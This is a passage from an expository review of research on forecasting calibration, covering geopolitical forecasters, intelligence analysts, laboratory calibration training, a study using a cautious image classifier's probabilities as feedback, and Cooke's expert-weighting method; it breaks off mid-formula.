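In the first week, untrained people working alone scored little better than 0.5, which they would have scored on yes-or-no questions by always saying 50%. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as the untrained people did in the last. Calibration worsened much less than accuracy when the deadline was far away. Forecasters were right less often, but they were also less confident, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy stayed small.

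Evidence on forecasts spanning decades is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that old long-range forecasts are often hard to score, even more so than short-range ones. Tetlock had collected some that could be scored. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Once the outcomes were known in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with other forecasters. They scored the forecasts on the simpler scale, where always saying 50% earns 0.25.

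| | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had twice the resolution of the other forecasters. When they thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists had spent about a minute on each country, so this is fairly good evidence of intuitive skill at forecasting over long periods. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage.

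Calibration errors were small in every group, but, like Judge A, the forecasters could come close to calibration just by knowing that the events were rare. Tetlock had chosen things that seldom change, and 65% of all the probabilities were 0%. A person who answered 0% to every nuclear question would have had a calibration error of only about 0.007.

Brier scores worsened as the forecast horizon lengthened, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Scores would have worsened somewhat even if the forecasters had lost no skill, because more events occur in 25 years than in 5, and the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula rises as a rare event becomes more common.

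Long forecasts also involve arithmetic that people find difficult. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in n periods is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Someone who estimates a 20% risk over five years should therefore estimate 36% over ten years and 67% over 25, unless they expect the yearly risk to change. Forecasters who started at 10% or more tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. The proliferation specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

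Tetlock and colleagues also used these forecasts to test the excuse that an event had almost happened. They rescored the nuclear forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and the specialists kept their advantage. When they rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, the specialists still had no significant advantage.

Rescoring made more difference to forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. A single 25-year period can't establish which estimate was closer to the true risk.

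Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study's samples were tiny, its questions were easier than most, and the period was fairly calm. The results count against the claim that long-range political forecasting is always hopeless, but they do not show how people would do on more typical questions.

### Learning where regularity is weak

The tournament questions had little in common. By Keren's account of related items, the outcome of an Italian confidence vote should teach a forecaster little about a North Korean missile test. This fits the lack of improvement from year to year. Yet less than an hour of training helped on all kinds of questions, whereas the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiment did not carry over to new content.

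A likely reason is that the training taught people how to make unrelated questions comparable. Each prime minister's crisis is different, but a forecaster can count how often prime ministers in trouble have left office within four months. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to mark which of the principles they had been taught they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on such comparison classes were more accurate than the rest, but using the lessons on political reasoning, such as those about leaders and institutions, made no clear difference. The forecasters chose when to use each principle, so comparison classes may have helped partly because people used them where good ones existed.

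Forecasters who revised their estimates more often were more accurate. There may be few valid cues to a political event a year ahead, but more appear as the deadline approaches. A forecaster who can't see far ahead can therefore still be calibrated by staying near the base rate at first and becoming more confident as evidence arrives.

Forecasters who use base rates can still be surprised by a particular event. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. That score alone is not a good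 reason to abandon the base rate, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

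## Intelligence analysts and national security officials

Military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts judge many of the same questions as the tournament volunteers, but they rarely see a score afterwards. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so they don't know which biases their analysts have. In two of the largest studies of these professions, officials from dozens of countries were severely overconfident in a quick survey, while Canadian analysts were underconfident in the forecasts they wrote for their government.

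### Officials answering a survey

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys that the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman conducted between 2015 and 2023 with 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School, and nearly three-quarters were on active military duty. In most classes over 90% took part, so the sample wasn't limited to people who enjoy such surveys.

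Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman told the officials not to look up the answers.

| Stated probability | Statements that were true | Needed to beat an answer of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 65% |
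| 90% | 57% | 70% |
| 95% | 62% | 72.5% |

The article's introduction gives 58% instead of 57% for the middle row. When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, and military officers did no better than civilians.

The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. About one in six scored worse than someone picking probabilities at random would on average.

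### How knowledge can score worse than ignorance

The officials did know something, because statements they gave high probabilities were true more often than those they gave low ones. But they lost more from overconfidence than they gained from this knowledge.

Suppose an official gives a probability p, above 50%, to statements that prove true with frequency h. Her expected Brier score is

p² − h(2p − 1).

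This is better than 0.25 only if h is greater than (p + 0.5)/2, which is halfway between 50% and the probability she stated. An official who says 90% therefore has to be right more than 70% of the time to do better than if she had said 50%. The last column of the table comes from this formula, and the officials fell short in every row.

Murphy's formula shows how much overconfidence worsened their Brier scores. Suppose an official assigns 90% to half of the statements and 10% to the rest, and that 57% of the first half and 32% of the second prove true, the same rates as for the whole group. Her Brier score is the uncertainty (0.247) plus her calibration error (0.079) minus her resolution (0.016), which comes to 0.310. If she had said 60% and 40% instead, roughly as Friedman advises, she would have scored 0.235 with the same knowledge.

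Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement. Those who were more certain on average also tended to score worse, but they may have known as much as their classmates. When a whole group knows little about the questions, those who give the most extreme answers will score worst even if everyone is equally well informed.

### Believing what the question proposes

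When officials gave a statement a 10% chance of being true, it was true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 33 points for statements they gave a 90% chance. They seemed more inclined to believe a false statement than to reject a true one, but the difference could also have arisen because the survey happened to contain more false statements than true ones.

To find out, Friedman wrote some questions in two opposite versions and gave each version to a random half of the class. One half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

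Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with the claims they are asked to judge. The bias adds only about five points to each claim, so most of the 33-point gap must have another source. But it may still matter a lot when an agency considers only one explanation. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts could have counteracted the bias by estimating the chances of centrifuges, rockets and other uses side by side.

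The survey also included about 2,500 forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident about these than about present facts. This may just be because the forecasts were harder. Friedman had no way to match the two kinds of question for difficulty.

Some officials answered in words instead of percentages, using a list recommended to American intelligence agencies. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. So unfamiliarity with percentages can't be the only reason the officials were overconfident.

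### A two-minute briefing

Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short briefing before the survey, while another 643 began without it. The briefing showed the calibration curve of earlier classes and explained that almost everyone in those classes would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

Those who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. Their answers averaged 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the others. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this greater caution, which makes sense because the briefing contained nothing about the topics of the questions.

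This result is more hopeful than Kahneman's experience in the Israeli army. But the officials kept more than four-fifths of their certainty, and even the briefed group would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They took the survey right after reading the briefing, and Friedman acknowledges that the effect may be short-lived. He also acknowledges that officials in a classroom may be unusually willing to take advice. He had only one session with each class, so he could not provide the repeated practice with feedback that Kelly and Mandel's course gave intelligence analysts.

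The same briefing would also harm anyone who is already too cautious, because everyone gets the advice to be less certain, whatever their own record.

### Underconfident analysts in Canada

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found that Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious in their forecasts. It examined 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as 1/10 for the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. The finished reports omitted these numbers. Two experts from outside the unit later determined what had happened.

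The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, with a resolution of 0.182 and a calibration error of 0.016. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 points closer to 50% than their record warranted. They gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so noncommittal forecasts don't explain these results.

Mandel and Barnes tried correcting the forecasts by making them more extreme, for example replacing 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 points. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably work less well on new ones. Friedman's advice is the opposite of this correction and would have made these forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes warn that other agencies should study their own forecasts before copying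 the correction.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) studied 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. They converted the words into probabilities and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

### Haste, and who picks the questions

Friedman stresses that his survey measured officials' intuitions and not their finished analysis. Officials naturally put less effort into the survey than they would into a real decision. He argues that their intuitions still matter, because first impressions influence later deliberation and leaders sometimes decide without much deliberation. His example is the Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after the invasion.

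Haste explains why the officials knew few of the answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why they were so sure of their answers, since a person with ten seconds to answer can still say 55%. Haste would explain the overconfidence only if people also need time to notice how little they know. That may well be true, if an answer comes to mind at once and the reasons against it only come later.

The choice of questions may matter more. The Canadian researchers remark in Policy Options that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. A group that is right 94% of the time can't be more than six points overconfident on average, even if its members claim certainty every time. Friedman's officials faced much harder questions, so they had far more room to be overconfident. He also gave one War College class's survey to 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a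 website for small paid tasks, and they were roughly as overconfident as the officials. This fits the hard-easy effect, which implies that hard questions make almost everyone overconfident.

Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the Canadian results. The analysts were underconfident by 10.6 points on forecasts that experts had classed as harder and by 4.4 points on easier ones, the opposite of what the hard-easy effect predicts. In the later study, the key judgments highlighted in the reports were as accurate as the rest, so trivial forecasts hadn't inflated the record. But even the "harder" forecasts were not very hard for these analysts, whose discrimination on them was 0.91, better than doctors achieved in any of the tasks in Dawson's review. We therefore can't tell from the Canadian data how the same analysts would have done on questions like Friedman's.

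The analysts also decided what to forecast and how to word it. When they were unsure, they could write that something "might" happen, and about 16% of their forecasts were too vague to receive a number. Of the numbered forecasts, 20% had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out both groups had made the analysts look more accurate. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, and including the forecasts with unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090. No similar correction is possible for questions the analysts avoided altogether.

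The uncertainty term was 0.240, close to its maximum of 0.25, which means that about 40% or 60% of the forecast statements came true. It does not show that the outcomes were hard to predict. An analyst who is sure that five leaders will stay in office could write one statement about each, saying that three will stay and two will fall, and give the last two statements a probability of 0%. The uncertainty term would again be 0.240, although no leader's position was in doubt.

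### Whether review makes analysts cautious

Another explanation from Mandel and Barnes is that analysts have to defend their forecasts. A manager reviewed each forecast, and analysts usually consulted other experts and officials before finishing a report. The analysts knew that sceptical readers might hold them personally responsible for errors. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously. In laboratory experiments, people who expect to justify their judgments have been less overconfident.

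The Canadian forecasts fit this explanation, because the analysts were more underconfident about subjects that mattered more to policymakers, where a mistake would be more embarrassing. Friedman likewise suggests that organisations may check their members' natural overconfidence, and even overcorrect it. But the Canadian study had no comparison group of unreviewed forecasts, and it did not compare the analysts' first numbers with the ones their managers approved.

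Other reviewed reports have done much worse. Friedman cites a study by Stastny and Lehner of 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports, which were poorly calibrated overall. Several analysts from different agencies contributed to each report and agreed on its conclusions. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. Events with an implied probability of around 70% happened in 8 of 24 cases, and those at around 50% happened in 2 of 22.

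Some of that error may have come from the translation, since readers of the same report sometimes disagreed by 50 points or more. It may also matter that the researchers, not the reports' writers, wrote the questions. If so, the Canadians' good results may be due as much to being free to choose what to forecast as to their managers' scrutiny.

### American estimates of nuclear proliferation

The clearest evidence that review is not enough comes from the United States in the 1950s. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examines almost 200 judgments about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. The judgments come from National Intelligence Estimates, formal joint assessments that the American intelligence agencies produced under the supervision of a senior board. Nearly 80% of the testable judgments were correct, but figures in the article's online appendix show that the early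 ones were very inaccurate.

| Probability given | Proved true, 1957–58 | Proved true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

The full set of these figures gives an average Brier score of about 0.38 for the first period and 0.12 for the second. The reviewed estimates from 1957 and 1958 were therefore less accurate than answering 50% to every question would have been. Most of the errors were predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons when it didn't. Friedman found a similar readiness to believe claims in his survey.

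Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and he tests several other explanations for their improvement. The share of estimates too vague to check did not rise. Eight of the board's 13 members from 1957 were still serving in both 1958 and 1960, while the share of correct judgments rose from 56% to 92%. New spy satellites mostly photographed nuclear programmes in countries other than those where the estimates had improved. The agencies also became more accurate about the same countries, including West Germany, Japan and Sweden, so they had not merely switched to easier ones.

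The improvement came too soon for ordinary outcome feedback to explain all of it. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so in 1960 many of the earlier forecasts were still years from their end dates. The gains were also concentrated in countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958. For these, the Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065, while judgments about other countries improved much less. Estimates for the target countries had been the worst and so had the most room to improve, but the difference suggests that the agencies had mainly learned more about particular countries. That knowledge would have made many of their confident judgments correct without teaching them how sure to be about a country they knew less well.

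## Calibration training in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate learning about a subject from learning how sure to be. Psychologists can give people calibration feedback, which compares their stated probabilities with how often they were right over many questions, without teaching them anything about the subject. Or they can give outcome feedback, which is the right answer after each question, and leave people to notice whether they are too sure.

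### Seeing one's own record

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, asked people to answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. For each question, people chose between two answers and gave the probability that they were right. After every session they received their calibration curve and several scores, which they discussed with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Nobody told them the correct answers, so they couldn't have improved by learning facts.

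Participants' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. Ten more sessions and 2,000 more questions added very little. In a second experiment with only three sessions, the improvement again came almost entirely after the first round. These results don't fit well with the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison of calibration to physical fitness, which people build through repetition.

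One round of training may be enough because trainees have little to learn. Suppose a trainee said she was 90% sure of each of forty answers, and thirty were right. A calibrated person would do that badly less than one time in a hundred, so she has good reason to think her 90% is too high. In the next session, she can correct it by saying 75% when she feels equally sure.

The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A follow-up study shows that it lasted better than it transferred to other tasks.

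### Easy and hard questions

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their 24 trainees three months to a year after training. They compared these trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight experts, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence. The 500 questions asked, for example, whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people, or which of two historical events happened first.

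| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Judgments of 100% | 22% of all judgments | 10% | 8% |
| Correct after a judgment of 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trainees claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained people, so the training had probably lasted. But the last row shows that they had not learned to adjust their confidence enough to the difficulty of the questions. Sensitivity is the rise in average confidence from the harder half of the questions to the easier half, divided by the rise in the share answered correctly. Ideally it would be 1. Overall, people got 58% of the harder questions right and 81% of the easier ones. At a sensitivity of 0.30, their confidence would rise by only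 about 7 points, when it should rise by more than 23.

The trainees were no more sensitive to difficulty than people with no training. They had become less confident about everything, which gives good calibration only on a test of the right difficulty. This test suited them because they got 67% right, the same as in the last round of their training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the trainees' good calibration may have been luck. They estimated that the trainees would be best calibrated when they got 63% right, and the untrained people when they got about 78% right. On a fairly easy test, the untrained people might therefore look better calibrated.

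The experts had read that people are overconfident, and they overcorrected. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the others, although they may have been before reading any of the research. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a research programme that included this study, claims that the experts were no more sensitive than untrained people. The study's figures contradict that, since only two of the 12 untrained people were more sensitive than the least sensitive expert.

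### Teaching the subject

Most professional education teaches people about their subject but not about their confidence. Stone and Opel (2000) compared the two kinds of teaching in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They showed 100 slides of paintings, sculptures and other works to 84 students who knew little about art. For each slide, the students estimated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages.

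Stone and Opel then randomly divided the students into three groups. Students in one group received their own calibration curves and talked with an experimenter for a few minutes, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities when they weren't justified. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on the art of each period. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

| | Calibration feedback | Art lecture | Neither |
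|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides, correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides, overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Easy slides, correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides, overconfidence (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |

Calibration feedback made the students less overconfident but no better at dating art. The lecture raised their accuracy by 14 points on the hard slides and 7 on the easy ones, but it raised their confidence by about 15 points on both, so they became more overconfident about the easy slides. Stone and Opel think the students behaved reasonably, because they knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much. The lecture had also presented the features of each period as rather firm rules.

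The Dutch interns who practised on chest X-rays avoided this, probably because they learned after every X-ray whether they had been right and could see that they were still making mistakes.

Calibration feedback did not teach Stone and Opel's students which slides deserved more confidence. Afterwards, most of their probabilities were between 30% and 70%, and they were slightly underconfident about the easy slides, as one would expect if they had followed the advice they were given to avoid extremes. Because they received both this advice and a calibration curve, it is impossible to say how much the curve contributed. Their overconfidence fell clearly more than the untrained group's only on the hard slides.

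### Learning only the answers

Calibration feedback would be unnecessary if people became calibrated just by learning whether they were right. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) write in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* that such outcome feedback does not improve calibration, citing a 1994 study of perceptual judgments by Baranski and Petrusic. But Stone and Opel cite a later experiment by the same two researchers in which outcome feedback improved calibration when the judgments were difficult.

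Stone and Opel propose that outcome feedback helps when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. They describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. By contrast, in a study by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were.

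In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) reviewed a small set of earlier experiments and found a pattern that fits Keren's account of related items. Outcome feedback generally had no effect on confidence in answers to unrelated general-knowledge questions. But when Winman and Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes, overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block of questions among those who got feedback and persisted among those who did not.

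Related questions were not always enough, however. Subbotin asked people to compare the sizes of European capitals or countries, and feedback reduced underconfidence on the easy pairs but not overconfidence on the hard ones. Feedback also did not help Winman and Juslin's participants judge which of two weights was heavier, even though these comparisons were very closely related.

Niu and Harvey gave 87 people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. For each country, people forecast the next year's inflation and estimated the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. About half of them learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, but nobody did after the last ten.

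People who got feedback were 24 points overconfident in both halves of the experiment. Those who did not were 29 points overconfident in the first half and 38 in the second, seemingly because they assumed that practice was making them better. Feedback stopped people from assuming this, but they were still about 48% confident in forecasts that were right about a quarter of the time. Feedback left the hard-easy effect unchanged. It lowered overconfidence by about the same amount for easy and difficult countries, much as calibration feedback had done for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees.

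### Cheaper training

Giving each trainee calibration feedback in person takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities had the larger population. One group learned the right answer after each question and their percentage of correct answers after each block. Another group also received a score for each probability they gave and learned after each block how overconfident or underconfident they had been. A control group received neither kind of feedback. Calibration did not improve with either kind.

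This is hard to reconcile with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results. The questions were closely related, and one group did receive calibration feedback. The samples were also many times larger than in the earlier experiments, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

A more likely explanation is that people had to work out for themselves how to use the feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees could see from their curves which probabilities were too high, and somebody went through the curves with them. Stone and Opel had students repeat the advice before the second test. A person who learns only that she was 8 points overconfident in the last block still doesn't know whether to lower all her probabilities or only those of 100%. There may also have been little overconfidence to remove if the city pairs were easy.

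Personal instruction does not seem essential, though. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, trained business students with an app and tested them on college football forecasts. The 153 students made 52 each over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took under 30 minutes and modestly improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the benefit carried over to a new subject and to real forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found this by comparing students matched on similar characteristics, and they regard the result only as a proof of concept.

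The Good Judgment Project's hour of training improved people's forecasts on political questions for months, although it also taught them to look for base rates, which may explain some of the benefit. Hegeman and colleagues count *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone and colleagues, 2023) among the programmes that combine instruction with personal feedback. If the instruction is what improves calibration, a computer may be able to provide it.

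In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course took three to four hours and combined repeated tests, both kinds of feedback, and exercises such as imagining that one's answer was wrong and explaining why. It also taught the "equivalent bet". An analyst who thinks she is 90% sure that a figure lies within a range imagines choosing between betting on that range and spinning a wheel that wins the same prize 90% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should widen her range.

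Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations in two formats. In one, they gave ranges that should contain the true population 90% of the time. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. In the other, they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true. They were underconfident in these judgments before the course and more so afterwards. The analysts who improved most in one format were not especially likely to improve in the other.

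Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general but no better at judging what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. But a general loss of confidence explains why the course helped with one format and hurt with the other. The two-minute briefing for national security officials could have the same mixed effect.

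### Learning from a cautious classifier

Hegeman and colleagues tried a different kind of feedback, showing people an image classifier's uncertainty about each case. The classifier was trained to identify blasts, which are immature white blood cells. Too many of them can be a sign of cancer. The classifier was correct about 94% of the time.

The 300 participants were novices recruited online. After studying some examples, they looked at 100 images of cells, gave the probability that each was a blast, and learned the right answer each time. They then judged another 100 images and saw the classifier's output after each one. Finally, they took a test without the right answers or the classifier's output, and earned a bonus that depended on their Brier scores.

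Hegeman and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to each of three versions of the classifier's output. The first group saw the original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate classifier because it had learned from human judgments and reproduced their level of certainty. The second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the classifier's accuracy. Over 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

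| | Calibration error with right answers | Calibration error in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | about the same |
| Labels only | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. A probability that is well calibrated for a classifier that is right 94% of the time would be overconfident for a novice who is right 70% of the time, even though both are looking at the same cell. The labels-only group was given 100 correct answers and then 100 labels that were nearly always correct, but its calibration did not improve. This agrees with the other evidence that outcomes alone often don't calibrate people.

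To describe how people's probabilities changed, Hegeman and colleagues used a model based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The model is

logit(true frequency) = α · logit(stated probability) + β.

If a person is perfectly calibrated, α is 1 and β is 0. If β is above 0, the person's probabilities of a blast are generally too low. If α is below 1, the probabilities are too extreme. The group that saw the cautious classifier had an average α of 0.29 beforehand. With that α and a β of 0, a cell called 90% likely to be a blast would have about a 65% chance of being one. By the final test, the group's α had risen to 0.55, which would raise that chance to about 77%. In the other two groups, α barely changed.

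A rise in α doesn't show that people learned which cells were hard to classify. Suppose a person halves the log-odds of every answer, so that 90% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 25% and 50% stays the same. Her α doubles from 0.29 to 0.58, even if she has learned nothing about cells.

Hegeman and colleagues therefore looked for learning that a general shift couldn't explain. They used each person's fitted α and β to replace every stated probability with the frequency it implied, both before the classifier and in the final test. This removes a general shift, because 90% before and 75% after would both become about 65%. If people had learned to be surer about easy cells and less sure about hard ones, their corrected probabilities would be more spread out in the final test.

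The corrected probabilities were only slightly more spread out, by about the same amount in all three groups, including the one that had seen no probabilities. Accuracy had also improved by a similar amount in each group, about three percentage points. People who saw the cautious classifier had apparently adopted its general level of certainty without learning which cells were uncertain. This test is somewhat informal, since Hegeman and colleagues had not planned it and compared the distributions by eye on a graph, but their measures of accuracy and resolution support the same conclusion.

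The experiment had no group that was only told to be less sure. Such a group might have improved just as much, which would mean the classifier's probabilities for individual cells were unnecessary. The final test took place in the same session, so the benefit may not last or carry over to other tasks.

### Changing the feeling or the number

*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a trainee who finds that she is right 65% of the time when she says she is 80% sure, and decides to report 65% whenever she feels that way. This changes the number she reports but not how sure she feels. Training could also make people feel less sure, for example by making them think of reasons why they might be wrong.

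On balance, the experiments suggest that training mostly changes the number people assign to a given feeling of confidence. They become less overconfident but no better at telling which answers deserve more confidence, as happened with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, Stone and Opel's students, and Hegeman's novices. Perceptronics likewise called the experts' lower confidence a "technical correction" and argued that greater sensitivity would require a change in how people think.

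The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person who felt slightly less sure of everything would produce the same results. These experiments scored only what people reported, and a better experiment would also look at what they do. Meyer's more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests, so one could train half of a group of internists and see whether the trained half then asks for more.

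Koriat and colleagues doubted that people merely learn to use the percentage scale, because the training had limited transfer to other tasks. But a trainee might learn that she is right only 75% of the time when she says 90% on general-knowledge questions, and see no reason to apply that to a different task.

Teaching people to attach different numbers to their feelings of confidence can improve calibration even if the original error was in the feelings. Perceptronics describes experiments that tried to improve how people express confidence as a number. One gave people long instructions on what a probability means, and another had them sort questions by how much they knew before giving any numbers. Neither reduced overconfidence. In earlier work, asking people why they might be wrong did reduce it, which fits Koriat's view that the feeling of confidence is inflated. However, a later experiment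 that asked for reasons both for and against their answers found no improvement.

If training changes only the number a trainee reports, the correction will fail when the questions become much easier or harder. A trainee who has learned to say 75% instead of 90% will be too cautious on easy questions and may still be too sure on very hard ones. She needs a new record of her estimates and results to find out how far off she is, because she can't tell from her feeling of confidence.

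A bad record doesn't always call for a correction. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Dawid had proved that coherent forecasters must expect to be well calibrated, but this holds in general only if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they can expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an economist gives each of ten countries a 70% chance of avoiding a recession because she thinks there is a 30% chance of an oil shock that would push them all into recession. She expects to be right about all ten or none. If the shock comes, her record will look terrible, but it amounts to a single unlucky forecast and is no reason to lower her next 70% forecast.

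## Expert panels scored on questions with known answers

Instead of training experts to be better calibrated, an analyst who needs estimates soon can measure how well calibrated they already are and rely mainly on those who do best. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this called the classical model. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists some of its uses, including nuclear safety studies for the European Union and the United States, a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, and the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the method supported decisions from 1995 to 2018.

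Nobody can answer the main questions in such studies, called target questions, from existing data, so the experts also answer seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will. In one panel on food-borne illness, a seed question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested for Salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200.

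Seed questions provide a form of proxy feedback. An expert's answers to them can be checked, and the results determine how much weight to give her answers to the target questions, which can't be checked.

### The calibration score

Each expert gives three values for every question. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below her lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below her middle value (her median), and a 95% chance that it is below her highest. The three values divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

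The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each range. With N seed questions, let s be the share of answers in a range and p the share expected there. The analyst calculates

T = 2N · Σ s ln(s/p),

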